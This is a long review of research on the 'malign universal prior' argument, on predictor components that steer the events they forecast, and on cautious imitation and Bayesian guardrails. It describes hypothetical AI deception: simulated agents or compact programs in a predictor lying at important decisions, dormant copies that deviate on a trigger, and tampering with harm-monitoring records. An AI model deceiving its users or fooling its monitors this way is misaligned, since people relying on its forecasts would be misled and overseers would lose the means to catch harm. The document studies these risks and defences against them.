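|---|---|---|
| Physics and starting conditions | 400 bits | 400 bits |
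| Rule for what to output | 1,000 bits | 600 bits |
| One civilisation in 1,000 tries | none | 10 bits |
| Agents choose this camera from a trillion targets | none | 40 bits |
| Total | 1,400 bits | 1,050 bits |

The camera's rule is long because it has to single out one small object in a vast universe. The agents can put their message somewhere easier to describe, such as the most energetic events in their universe. They still have to pick the camera's data from everything they would like to influence, which takes 40 bits if there are a trillion equally attractive targets. In this example the program with agents is 350 bits shorter, so its prior odds are about 10^105 to 1. The advantage disappears if the agents have more than 2^390 (about 10^117) targets.

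One objection is that the simplest output rules start reading at the beginning of time, long before any agents exist. Christiano replies that this affects both programs, since the camera did not exist at the beginning of time either. Xu adds that "start at a very large number" takes few extra bits if the number is round. An output rule could also wait for some pattern that never occurs naturally, and the agents could take as long as they liked before producing it.

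### Whether agents can learn what their program outputs

Michael Cohen objects to the second and third steps. In the usual definition, the machine keeps its working memory and its output on separate tapes, and it can write to the output tape but never read it. The simulated universe exists in the working memory, so nothing in it depends on what the machine has printed, and its inhabitants can never observe the output. For every machine that prints 1 in some situation, an equally simple one contains the same universe and prints 0. In Cohen's example, a machine has ten internal states, and 80 instructions with three options each govern its output. The inhabitants would face 3^80 equally likely possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. They would also have no reason to think that a special-looking place in their universe was connected to the output.

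Christiano replies that the agents can guess. Suppose they want people who have seen certain data to expect a 1 next. They send out the data followed by a 1, using photons of one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A program that decodes the frequencies backwards gets the first bit of the data wrong and drops out of the mixture. The remaining programs are those for which the agents guessed correctly, and they all predict a 1. A wrong guess therefore reduces the agents' weight but cannot push the prediction towards 0. The same ambiguity halves the weight of the camera program, because half of the possible machines would print the camera's bits inverted.

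Cohen doubted that rational agents would act on such a guess, since an uncertain person does not normally toss a coin and then behave as if the answer were known. Christiano answered that the agents could use many channels at once and ignore those they cannot control. The outcome then depends on whether a short output rule is more likely to pick up something that agents have set up on purpose or a camera built by people who weren't thinking about output rules. Christiano thought the agents would easily win that comparison. Cohen's symmetry argument does not refute this, because it shows only that the agents incur a penalty for their ignorance, and the camera's 1,000 bits may be a larger penalty.

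Cohen also pointed out that if the program had been printing before the agents evolved, its output must already match the data. The agents' best chance of keeping their weight would be to change nothing. Christiano's argument therefore needs channels that start printing only after the agents are ready.

### Choosing whom to influence

The universal prior has many versions, because program lengths depend on the choice of machine. Agents can concentrate on people whose version happens to favour them. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a version, and that about one decision in 1,000 is important enough to influence. The agents gain 30 to 40 bits on the cases they care about by ignoring the rest. Participants in the debate call this the anthropic update.

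Cohen argued that a program could make the same selection without any agents. It would go through possible worlds, find the data that people use for important decisions, and continue those data without deliberate errors. In the exchange with Christiano, Cohen estimated the length of each part of both programs. The estimates were ranges that Cohen thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer he would reach after another hour of thought.

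| Part of the description | Estimate | 50% range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| Output has not yet begun | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| Agents guess a channel correctly | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| Total for the program with agents | 96 bits | |
| Program that selects important data directly | 30 bits | 18–100 |

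On these estimates, the honest program is 66 bits shorter and has about 7 × 10^19 times as much weight. Christiano objected that if one program can search possible worlds for important decisions, another can search them for signals that agents have deliberately put up. He thought this would be easier, because the agents would choose whatever signal was easiest to find. Such a search would replace the first three rows of the table. Cohen agreed that it would save many bits, and his first guess was that the two kinds of search were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

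If both searches took 30 bits, the agents' two decisions would still add 20 bits, so the honest program would be a million times more likely. Christiano found the estimate that only one civilisation in a million would try surprising but not indefensible. He also thought a search for deliberate signals would avoid many of these extra bits, because it would mostly find civilisations that had already decided to send signals. Small changes in these guesses are enough to reverse the result.

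The agents also need a reason to devote resources to this, because they have to simulate many other universes to predict who uses the prior and for what. Xu replies that they could spread the computation over many targets. Christiano conceded that the universal prior might be benign, once it had taken in real data, if good predictions needed an exact simulation of history that took a great deal of computation. He added that this would not help someone who can only reason roughly about the prior, because that person couldn't tell whether the agents' simulation was exact.

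Xu also considers what happens if people everywhere recognise the danger and refuse to base decisions on the universal prior. Agents would then gain nothing by controlling it. But they would still have a reason to control it if even a few civilisations with enormous computing power started using a close approximation before noticing the problem.

### Agents inside programs that cannot compute the prior

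In 2024 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist questioned whether the agents could carry out the third step. They live inside a computer program, and no program can calculate the universal prior, so they cannot use it themselves or simulate anyone who does. At best they can simulate people who use a computable substitute. A substitute has to give answers in a reasonable time, so it would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates billions of years of evolution before printing anything is extremely slow. The agents could influence the universal prior, but they could only predict how people use the substitute, in which they would have almost no weight.

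Another difficulty arises if the substitute does include the agents' own program. To see what the substitute will do, the agents have to simulate a computer that is simulating them. Each layer runs more slowly than the one outside it, so the simulated agents are always behind the real ones. The real agents would therefore see someone read their output only long after they had produced it, when they could no longer change it.

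Respondents suggested that rough reasoning would be enough. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust and exploit that without simulating the government. Christiano had also said he was imagining users who reason about features of the prior without running all its programs. Nostalgebraist agreed that someone might understand a search well enough to steer it without being able to carry it out, but objected that presentations of the argument took this for granted.

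If the user stops every program after T steps, a universe whose agents need more than T steps to evolve contributes nothing. A commenter on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) recommended limiting both the running time and the length of programs. The resulting predictor is computable, and its total error exceeds that of any program within the limits by at most a fixed number of bits. Another commenter replied that the search might find a compact program that makes predictions by its own methods and has its own goals. Such a program could stay within the error bound and make its one false prediction when doing so would best serve those goals. The limits would not rule this out, because the program would not need to simulate a universe.

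A milder option is the speed prior, which also penalises a program by the logarithm of its running time. A program that runs for 2^100 steps, about 10^30, loses 100 bits. In the camera example, the program with agents would lose its 350-bit lead only if it ran 2^350 times as long as the program that reads the camera. But the camera-reading program also simulates a whole universe, so under a speed prior both might lose to a rough, fast model of the camera's surroundings. Xu reports that the researcher Evan Hubinger warned that even very fast programs could be malign, because they may work by finding and running other programs that are not themselves as fast as possible.

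### Gaining weight and using it

Christiano claimed that accurate agents gain weight on average. Let q be the distribution of the data that people feed into the universal prior when they make important decisions, weighted by the importance of the decision. If the agents reproduce q, their log odds against a rival with distribution r change on average by the KL divergence of q from r. This is never negative, so the data cannot hurt the agents on average across these uses. In any particular use, a program that specialises in that data can still gain on them. In the camera example, the program that reads the camera gains up to 40 bits as the data show which of the trillion targets is the real one.

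Cohen accepted the mathematics but noted that it applies only to agents who have gained full control of their output and made it resemble q. In Cohen's view, such agents start with very little weight.

The researcher John Wentworth made a different objection in a review of Xu's post. The log(1/w) bound implies that, with enough data, the universal prior predicts about as well as the best program in any computable world, so agents who keep distorting their predictions must eventually lose their influence. Wentworth concluded that they are a threat only where this guarantee fails, for example because the world reacts to the predictions. Christiano answered that agents could save their distortions for important decisions where feedback never comes, or comes too late to prevent a catastrophe. Wentworth thought this was closer to the central problem. Christiano agreed that the problem was unlikely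 to matter much in realistic cases. It arises when a predictor is far weaker than the agents inside its hypotheses, a situation that its designers should avoid for other reasons.

Influence from different civilisations might also cancel out, since their aims would differ. Xu replies that weight falls so quickly with length that the simplest interested civilisation would probably dominate any given decision. Even if 100 civilisations had equal weight, each could act with a probability of 1% and get about a hundredth of the influence, though this would require cooperation between agents who can never communicate.

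### A simpler argument about simulations

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without the universal prior. In the example, humanity builds a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. During a dispute with an alien civilisation, humanity asks the oracle whether the president will look back with approval on a war or on a concession. The ordinary evidence favours war. But the oracle reasons that simulations of such a moment take few resources, so most oracles in its position are probably inside one. It also reasons that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, and that they would show it an approving president only after a concession. It therefore predicts approval for the concession, and real people give up territory because the oracle thought it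 was probably in a simulation.

The oracle and the people who rely on it can disagree without either having made a mistake. A simulation that uses little compute might contain only the oracle and its observations. A farmer on the border has no reason to think that simulators would reproduce a farmer's life in detail, and so has better grounds than the oracle for believing that the world is real.

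Matolcsi thinks the larger problem is that the oracle's probability doesn't account for how much depends on each case. Suppose simulators run a million copies for every real decision, but a real decision affects a billion times as much as a simulated one. The probability that a given decision is real is about one in a million, but the real decision counts for 99.9% of the total when each decision is weighted by how much it affects. A person who cares about consequences should therefore act almost as if the world were certainly real, even while believing it probably isn't.

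If the universe is infinite, there may be infinitely many real decisions and infinitely many simulated ones, so counting them no longer gives a probability. The universal prior gives one by weighting each decision by the length of its description, with more weight for shorter descriptions. A single simulation in an easily described place can then have the same effect as a million copies in the finite case.

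Matolcsi considers the two arguments otherwise the same. The oracle version avoids some of the technical objections, because it has no output tape and nobody has to compute the universal prior. But it relies on real civilisations running large numbers of simulations to deceive oracles, whereas in Christiano's version the agents can have influence merely because a short program describes them. Matolcsi also expects none of this to matter in the real world, at least in the intermediate term, because relying on an oracle is dangerous for more ordinary reasons.

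### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument on the grounds that reasoning with the universal prior is correct. If the prior assigned a high probability to being in a simulation, its user should do the same, and nobody would have been deceived. Wyeth changed position in 2025 after conversations at a conference. The hypotheses in the universal prior describe a stream of data, but they don't require the data to reach a predictor that is itself part of the world. Under these hypotheses, the data could just as well come from inside a star or from a cloud of dust.

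A person who uses the prior knows that only certain kinds of places contain computers making predictions, which the prior doesn't take into account. Agents who target decision makers use this fact too, so their program doesn't have to use bits to rule out stars and dust clouds, while the program that describes the real world does. Wyeth therefore considers the high probability of a simulation at least partly an error in the prior.

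Vanessa Kosoy had identified the same weakness in a review of Xu's post. Each hypothesis needs a bridge rule, which connects its physics to the predictor's observations, and malign hypotheses gain their advantage from having shorter bridge rules. Kosoy argues that this threatens Solomonoff induction and any other sufficiently powerful system that prefers simple explanations and treats its own observations as separate from the world. Kosoy's proposed alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, has no bridge rules, so malign hypotheses would lose their enormous advantage in length, though they would not be eliminated.

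Wyeth calls the user's universe Predictoria and the agents' universe Adversaria, and quotes a comparison of the two by Wei Dai. Both have the same physics, so they differ only in their starting conditions and in the address of the data. If Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria, and each has about the same weight as the real one, the simulations together outweigh it by a trillion to one, or about 40 bits. This assumes that Adversaria's starting conditions take no more bits to describe than Predictoria's, and that advanced civilisations commonly choose to run such simulations.

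Wyeth now says that the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed" but that it relies on demanding assumptions about Adversaria. Adversaria must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants must care strongly about universes they can never visit. They may also have to coordinate with similar civilisations, which could be difficult because agents who cannot compute the universal prior may struggle to reason about one another. Predictoria must be computable and able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

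Wyeth also expects the agents' weight to fall over time, because every important moment that passes without interference counts against them, but the fall could be very slow. Suppose agents with a tenth of the group's remaining weight try to interfere at each important decision. Each time the decision passes normally, the group loses that tenth, or about 0.15 bits. A 350-bit lead would last for about 2,300 such decisions. Wei Dai suggests that the weight need not fall at all, because simulators can restart their simulations from later points in Predictoria's history.

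Commenters on the post discussed whether a better decision rule could solve the problem. The argument in favour was that simulators gain nothing by simulating an agent that would never give in to them, so such an agent can assume that they won't. The reply was that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any decision rule, and those beliefs come from the prior that the simulators may already control. Neither side formalised its argument, partly because nobody has formalised the decision theory involved.

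### Disputes about logic and about size

In *Malign Prior Arguments* (February 2026), abramdemski collected ten posts as variations on Christiano's argument. According to the title of one, the prior is malign but this is not a big deal.

The disagreements about logic mostly concern what the agents can know. Cohen and nostalgebraist doubt that agents inside a program can form useful beliefs about an output they never observe, or about a prior they cannot compute. Christiano has a good answer to Cohen, because a wrong guess reduces the agents' weight but doesn't make their plan backfire. The question about the prior is less settled, because nobody has specified how a real person would use it or what the agents would need to know about that use. Another disagreement about logic is whether an agent's decision rule could remove the simulators' motive.

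The other disputes are about numbers. Few participants deny that some short programs contain agents, or that agents with enough weight might lie when lying benefits them. The participants disagree about how long the agents' program is compared with a camera's address or an honest search for important data, and about how many civilisations would try. The theory does not determine these numbers, because they depend on the universal machine. Sterkenburg points out that for any given string, the ratio between the probabilities from two versions of the prior can be anything. For example, one machine could give a one-bit address to the camera, and another could give one to the agents' message.

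## Components that influence the events being predicted

In Christiano's argument, the agents gain weight by predicting someone else's data, but some components can also change the data they predict. In *Bayesian Evolving-to-Extinction* (2020), Abram Demski argues that Bayes' rule then favours hypotheses that cause events only they expect, even if the mixture as a whole becomes less accurate.

The title comes from a comparison with a hypothetical gene that makes the air harder for everyone to breathe, but slightly less so for its carriers. The gene spreads because carriers do better than their neighbours, although the whole population is worse off. Demski admits that the title exaggerates, since nothing in the Bayesian version dies out.

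### Relative accuracy

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to what happened, so the change in odds depends only on how well each predicted relative to the other.

Suppose hypotheses A and B have equal weight, and B helps to cause an event to which A assigned a probability of 1/16 and B assigned 1/2. B's odds against A rise to 8:1, giving B 8/9 of the weight. The mixture assigned the event a probability of 9/32, so it loses 1.83 bits. In a round where both hypotheses predict a fair coin, the mixture loses only 1 bit and the weights stay equal. B loses 1 bit in either round, so it gains weight from the rare event only because A loses 4 bits.

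B's interference may fail, in which case B loses about 0.9 bits. The table shows averages over success and failure, in bits, for an event that would have a probability of 1/16 if B did nothing.

| What B does | A's loss | B's loss | Mixture's loss | B's gain on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Raises the probability to 1/2, and only B predicts this | 2.05 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
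| Raises the probability to 1/2, and both predict this | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Makes the event certain, and only B predicts this | 4.00 | 0 | 0.91 | 4.00 |
| Prevents the event, and both predict this | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, B triples its own expected loss and still gains weight relative to A. If B started at odds of 1:1,000, about ten such rounds would make their weights equal. In the last row, B makes the mixture's forecasts perfect but gains no weight relative to A, because A benefits just as much.

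The log(1/w) bound still holds, but it gives little protection because it compares the mixture with B on the events that actually happened. Over ten rounds like the second row, B loses 10 bits and the mixture loses at most 11. If B had not influenced the events, the mixture would have lost only about 3.4 bits.

### How a hypothesis could affect events

Demski's example is a Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses also write to diagnostic logs. People read the logs and pay more attention to hypotheses with more weight. A hypothesis could print stock tips, for instance, and readers who followed them would move prices. If a hypothesis prints a message that leads people to do something only it predicted, it gains weight, and its later messages get more attention.

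To gain weight by influencing events, a hypothesis must have a way to affect them, and its rivals must predict that effect less well than it does. The system must also keep updating the weights after the effect appears. If the operator freezes the weights, the hypothesis can still cause the event but gains no weight from it.

Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting events well, so one that predicted B's interference without taking part would gain exactly as much as B. Causing the event helps B because B's own program determines the message, so B can have information about the message that the others lack. In the discussion below the essay, Evan Hubinger asked whether this needs any planning. One participant doubted that a hypothesis would gain by writing random text to the logs. Hubinger answered that it would, provided that it predicted its own text better than its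 rivals did and that the logs were part of what the system had to predict.

Forecasts can also change events, so the logs are not essential. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* mentions a short story in which a forecasting system's prediction that stocks will rise makes them rise. Demski considers this version less clear-cut, since every hypothesis with some weight contributes to the forecast.

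A lone forecaster has the opposite incentive, to make events more predictable. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example in which a user wants an outcome that has probability 0.5 under one action and 0.25 under another. A forecaster scored by log loss has an expected loss of 1 bit if the user takes the better action and 0.81 bits if the user takes the worse one. It therefore does best by understating the outcome's probability under the better action, so that the user takes the worse one.

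Hudson proves that the motive to influence events disappears when each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, provided that all of them know the true probabilities. With log loss, the log odds between two Bayesian hypotheses are a running total of such relative scores. The motive returns if the forecasters have different knowledge. If one forecaster knows that the worse action has a 0.25 chance and its rival believes the chance is 0.5, the first gains an average of 0.19 bits by steering the user to that action. Hudson leaves unequal information as an open theoretical problem. In a toy experiment, relative scoring still worked when two forecasts came from randomly altered copies of one model, but neither copy had lasting private knowledge to exploit.

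### Objections and replies

One commenter objected that a hypothesis in probability theory is just an event, so it cannot want a better score or print a message. Demski replied that in a working system with a rich set of hypotheses, each may be code that does several things besides forecasting. Saying that it "wants" to score well means only that code of this kind tends to end up with more weight.

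Another commenter considered the logs a flaw in the design. Demski asked whether a designer should have to give up diagnostic logs, and pointed out that even brains leak information that an EEG can pick up. Removing the logs would not be enough if people base decisions on the forecasts. This reply is convincing for a forecaster that people rely on, but weaker for one whose forecasts nobody reads until the events are over.

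The same commenter asked how hypotheses could fight over a fixed training set. Demski agreed that they could not if the training set offers no opportunity for manipulation, and said that the argument applies mainly to systems that learn while in use. However, a network trained on fixed data may still learn a learning procedure, and that procedure could have the problem once the network is in use.

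Some systems also choose their own training examples, so their parts may be able to influence that choice during training. A commenter suggested that the parts might compete to have the system pick examples on which they do well. The commenter found it hard to see the harm, because a part that does unusually well must know something true that the rest do not. The exception is a part that created the facts it knows, like someone who wins a trivia contest about a story they wrote.

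### Traders who can cause the event

Demski compares the mixture to a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The match is exact if each trader divides their money between the two sides in proportion to their own probabilities. Suppose two traders have $100 each, and the first puts the event's probability at 1/16 while the second puts it at 1/2. The price that balances the two sides is 9/32 of a dollar, or about 28 cents, which matches the probability the mixture gave. The second trader spends $50 on the event and collects about $178 if it happens, which is 8/9 of the two traders' combined money.

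Rare events are the most profitable to cause. At a price of 1/16, a trader who can make the event happen earns $15 for each dollar bet, while one who can prevent it earns about 7 cents. Demski calls this the entropy-market problem. In the worst case, a market on how long a public figure will live rewards whoever kills that person. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) gives the more ordinary example of a congressional staffer who can both bet on a vote and influence it.

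Someone may have tampered with a thermometer in Paris to win a bet on the temperature. According to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), a trader on the Polymarket exchange bet $119 that the temperature on April 15 would pass about 64°F, and made $21,398. The sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded a spike that no other station in the area recorded. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) puts the total bet on the questioned contracts at roughly $1.4 million. Prosecutors opened an investigation on May 4, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. The sensor's reading decided the bet, so heating the sensor could have changed the outcome without changing the weather.

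There is much more evidence from Bitcoin contracts. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin's price rose over five minutes. After the contract launched, net order flow on the Binance exchange in the last ten seconds of each five-minute window rose by about 50%. When the bet was close to even, about a quarter of the resulting price change reversed within ten seconds, which would be unusual if the traders were reacting to news.

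Dai and colleagues classed the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. A side with a 90% to 100% chance just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when a late push went against it. Large trades against the favourite would move the price whatever the traders' motive, so this comparison is not conclusive. A rule change in August 2026 provides a better test. Polymarket began to settle on the average price over the last minute, so a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. The 921 accounts that Dai and colleagues had identified as manipulators from their profits made $7.4 million in manipulated windows during the 79 days before the change and $8,000 during the 79 days after it. Some decline was likely because the accounts were chosen for their profits, but the remaining pushes also stopped deciding outcomes.

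In the main sample, 821 such accounts made $8.2 million in manipulated windows and broke even in the other windows. Ranking traders by total profit would have made them look like excellent forecasters.

### Competition inside one network

Demski suggests that the parts of a single neural network might compete in a similar way. This relies on the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large, randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork, or ticket, that could match the whole network's accuracy if trained alone. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that the hypothesis holds broadly, though it has had little practical use.

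A commenter replied that gradient descent would remove neurons that pass on bad information, and that it is unclear where in a network the tickets are. Demski answered with a simplified network whose second-to-last layer has one neuron per ticket, so training mostly determines how much weight each ticket gets. A manipulative ticket could sometimes pass on bad information and still keep its weight if it predicted best overall and steered events towards cases that the other tickets predict badly.

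Recent experiments support the idea that parts of a network compete. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small networks on sequences from a set of random processes. A network could memorise the processes or learn a method that also works on new ones. Gibson and colleagues model its forecast as a weighted average of two subcircuits' forecasts,

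p = θ × p(B) + (1 − θ) × p(A),

where p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities that the subcircuits give to what happened. With log loss, gradient descent raises θ in proportion to (p(B) − p(A)) / p, so relative accuracy matters as it does under Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, a step with a learning rate of 0.01 would raise B's weight from 0.5 to about 0.516, compared with 0.889 under Bayes' rule. The subcircuit with less weight also gets a weaker training signal, much like a neglected expert under a router.

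An early lead can therefore decide the result. Networks ended up memorising when there were fewer than about 94 processes. Near that threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting point ended up with one solution or the other, and rarely anything in between. Slowing the learning of the general method roughly doubled the threshold, and making memorising easier raised it tenfold. An early lead doesn't always last, though. With somewhat more than 94 processes, the general method appeared first and memorising later replaced it.

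The competing parts of a network are less separate than the hypotheses in a mixture. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network to label handwritten characters. It first copied labels from examples in its input and later relied more on pairings it had memorised. The two strategies competed for the first layer but shared the second. Networks struggled to learn copying from data where no other strategy worked, but learned it quickly when given the second layer of a network that had ended up memorising. One strategy can therefore make a competing strategy easier to learn.

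The competitors are also hard to define. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) model a contest between a subnetwork that uses the right feature and one that uses a misleading shortcut. In their theory, training on all the data at once favours the shortcut, while training on small random batches favours the right feature. But they assume that the two subnetworks already exist and do not overlap. In the toy networks that Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) study in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, a winning ticket reflects how the network arranges its features more than any particular set of connections.

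In all these experiments, the data stayed the same whatever the network predicted, so no part could gain by changing events.

### What gradient descent leaves out

Even if a network's forecasts could influence the events it predicts, gradient descent would not reward that influence the way Bayes' rule does. Gradient descent calculates how each parameter affects the loss on the current data, and ordinarily ignores how today's forecast affects tomorrow's data. Demski notes that a network with this kind of influence might just change aimlessly.

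In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this with learners that predicted two random numbers, each zero on average. If a learner's forecast for one of them exceeded 0.5, the other became perfectly predictable in the next round. Learners trained by gradient descent almost never exploited this. They then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often accepted a worse forecast in one round to make the next round easier.

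Each learner had its own environment, so it alone received the benefit. When Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners between environments, the benefit went to a competitor, and the behaviour fell to nearly the same level as with gradient descent alone. This agrees with Demski's claim that selection does not favour making events easier for everyone to predict. The test did not cover the more worrying half of the argument, because no learner could make events harder for the others to predict.

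Rotation did not work in a simulated news service, where showing an article increased readers' interest in similar ones and could drive other readers away. Selecting among 20 recommenders made them more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster than gradient descent alone did.

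## Methods that limit how much one component can decide

Fixed share shortens the time a leading component stays in control after it fails, a falling learning rate reduces what a deceptive component gains by choosing when to deceive, and stacking and load balancing keep more than one component in use. None of these methods restrains a component the first time it misbehaves, which may be the only time that matters. Other methods try to limit the damage beforehand, either by not acting when plausible components disagree or by requiring components to earn their influence.

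### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a system that learns to act as a demonstrator would. Its components are models of the demonstrator, and each assigns a probability to every available action. The system updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts, but not when the system itself picks the action.

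The imitator uses only a top set of models, whose size depends on a number α between 0 and 1. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. If four models have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, an α of 0.1 admits the first two, 0.05 admits the first three and 0.01 admits all four.

For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. Suppose three top models give two actions probabilities of (0.7, 0.3), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9). The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.3, and with the remaining probability of 0.6 it asks the demonstrator to choose. If the third model later drops out of the top set, the minima become 0.6 and 0.3, and the imitator asks only 10% of the time.

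A model's weight determines only whether it is in the top set. Within the set, a model that barely qualified limits the imitator as much as the highest-weighted model does. Any model in the set can veto an action by giving it zero probability, as in a logarithmic pool, but here the vetoed probability goes to the demonstrator instead of the other actions.

This makes a dormant copy of the true model nearly harmless. When its trigger occurs, the copy and the original predict different actions. If both are in the top set, the imitator probably queries the demonstrator, whose answer counts against the copy. If the copy is outside the top set, its prediction has no effect. A Bayesian mixture would instead give the copy's action a small probability, which an optimizer could exploit.

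### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model, with prior weight w, stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If α is a hundredth of w, this probability is at least 99%.

While the true model is in the top set, the minimum for an action cannot exceed the demonstrator's own probability of taking it. If the imitator asks with probability θ, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator, so an action that the demonstrator would never take still has probability zero. If the first model is true in the three-model example, the second action has a total probability of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48, which is exactly 1.6 times the demonstrator's 0.3.

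The next theorem limits how often the imitator asks. With A available actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Since this is finite, θ must shrink towards zero, but the number of queries can still grow without limit. For example, θ could fall as one over the square root of the number of steps, which would mean about 2,000 queries in the first million steps.

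Another theorem shows that if a bad event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator acting. This requires that the true model stays in the top set, and that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The theorem's bound is extremely loose. With two actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.05, it is informative about the first ten steps only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below about 10^−199.

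### Half a million models of a travel agent

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator in a small simulation. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants a "yes" to each question with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 12 unknown probabilities and 531,441 possible models. A client quits if some other set of probabilities fits the recommendations so far more than 100 times better than the true set.

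With α set to 10^−14, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps across 20 runs, and no client ever quit. In most steps no client needed a recommendation. When one did, the imitator asked for help about 4% of the time. In one run, after 1,000 steps, the top models still gave one combination of answers probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44. The most probable model gave it 0.22, but the imitator cautiously used the lowest of these, 0.11.

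This could not have been predicted from the theorem on queries. If the models start with equal weights, the theorem's bound for the simulation is about 2 × 10^50, which is uninformative for any run with fewer steps. The guarantee about the top set is much more useful because it caps the chance of ever losing the true model at about one in 190 million.

### Assumptions and costs of the imitator

The simulation satisfies the main assumption by design, because the demonstrator is one of the half-million models. A real person will not match any computer model exactly, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that the assumption is often infeasible. If the true model is missing, all the top models could make the same mistake, and the imitator would act on it without querying the demonstrator.

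Designers must also choose α without knowing w, the prior weight of the true model. The recommended α is a few orders of magnitude below w, so they have to guess w. The imitator may drop the true model if α is too high, and it queries the demonstrator more often if α is too low. When α is a fixed fraction of w, halving w multiplies the bound on queries by about 16. Letting the imitator watch the demonstrator before it acts can raise the true model's weight quickly, but only if many of the other models make different predictions during that period.

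Computation is a harder problem. If the class contains only programs that run in linear time, a computer could in principle run the imitator, but Cohen and colleagues, in their work on dormant copies, call running it intractable. They suggest that an ensemble of networks might approximate the top set, but they are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important possibility in the posterior.

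They still recommend limiting an optimizer's KL divergence from the cautious imitator rather than from the ordinary Bayesian one. As long as the true model is in the top set, a policy's divergence from the cautious imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator. In the three-model example, a policy that always takes the first action has a divergence of 2.3 nats from the cautious imitator, compared with 0.36 from the demonstrator if the first model is true. A limit of 1 nat from the cautious imitator would forbid this policy, even though the same limit from the demonstrator would allow it. Sometimes no policy meets the limit, so the optimizer must be able to stop and ask. Staying close to what people might do also limits how far an agent can surpass them.

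### Bounding harm from a posterior

A system can use the same top set to judge whether an action is dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent whose proposed actions go through a guardrail. Here the components are theories of the world, and each gives a probability that the action will cause harm. The guardrail blocks the action if the highest probability from any top theory exceeds a threshold.

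Suppose the three top theories have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and risk estimates of 1%, 2% and 30%. The weighted average is 4.2%, so a guardrail that used this average with a 5% threshold would allow the action. The cautious guardrail uses 30% and blocks it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the cautious estimate for any action. This holds even if the data come from a changing environment.

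Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a game with ten actions, in which the agent earns rewards but dies if a single reward exceeds a limit. Each of 1,024 theories says which features of an action bring reward. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α near 1, it blocked little and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. If the theories start with equal weights, a 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.00005, so the settings that gave a reasonable balance may have had no useful guarantee.

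Even with a perfect estimate of each action's risk, one still has to choose a threshold. An agent that takes 25 actions in a row, each with a 10% chance of killing it, has a 93% chance of dying.

The guardrail also has to learn what counts as harm. One theory might predict harm itself, while another predicts what a monitoring system records as harm. Their predictions are identical while the records are accurate, as with an honest hypothesis and its dormant copy. If someone tampers with the records, the wrong theory will fit the data better. A small enough α probably keeps both theories in the top set until the tampering starts. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt, which the posterior average might not do.

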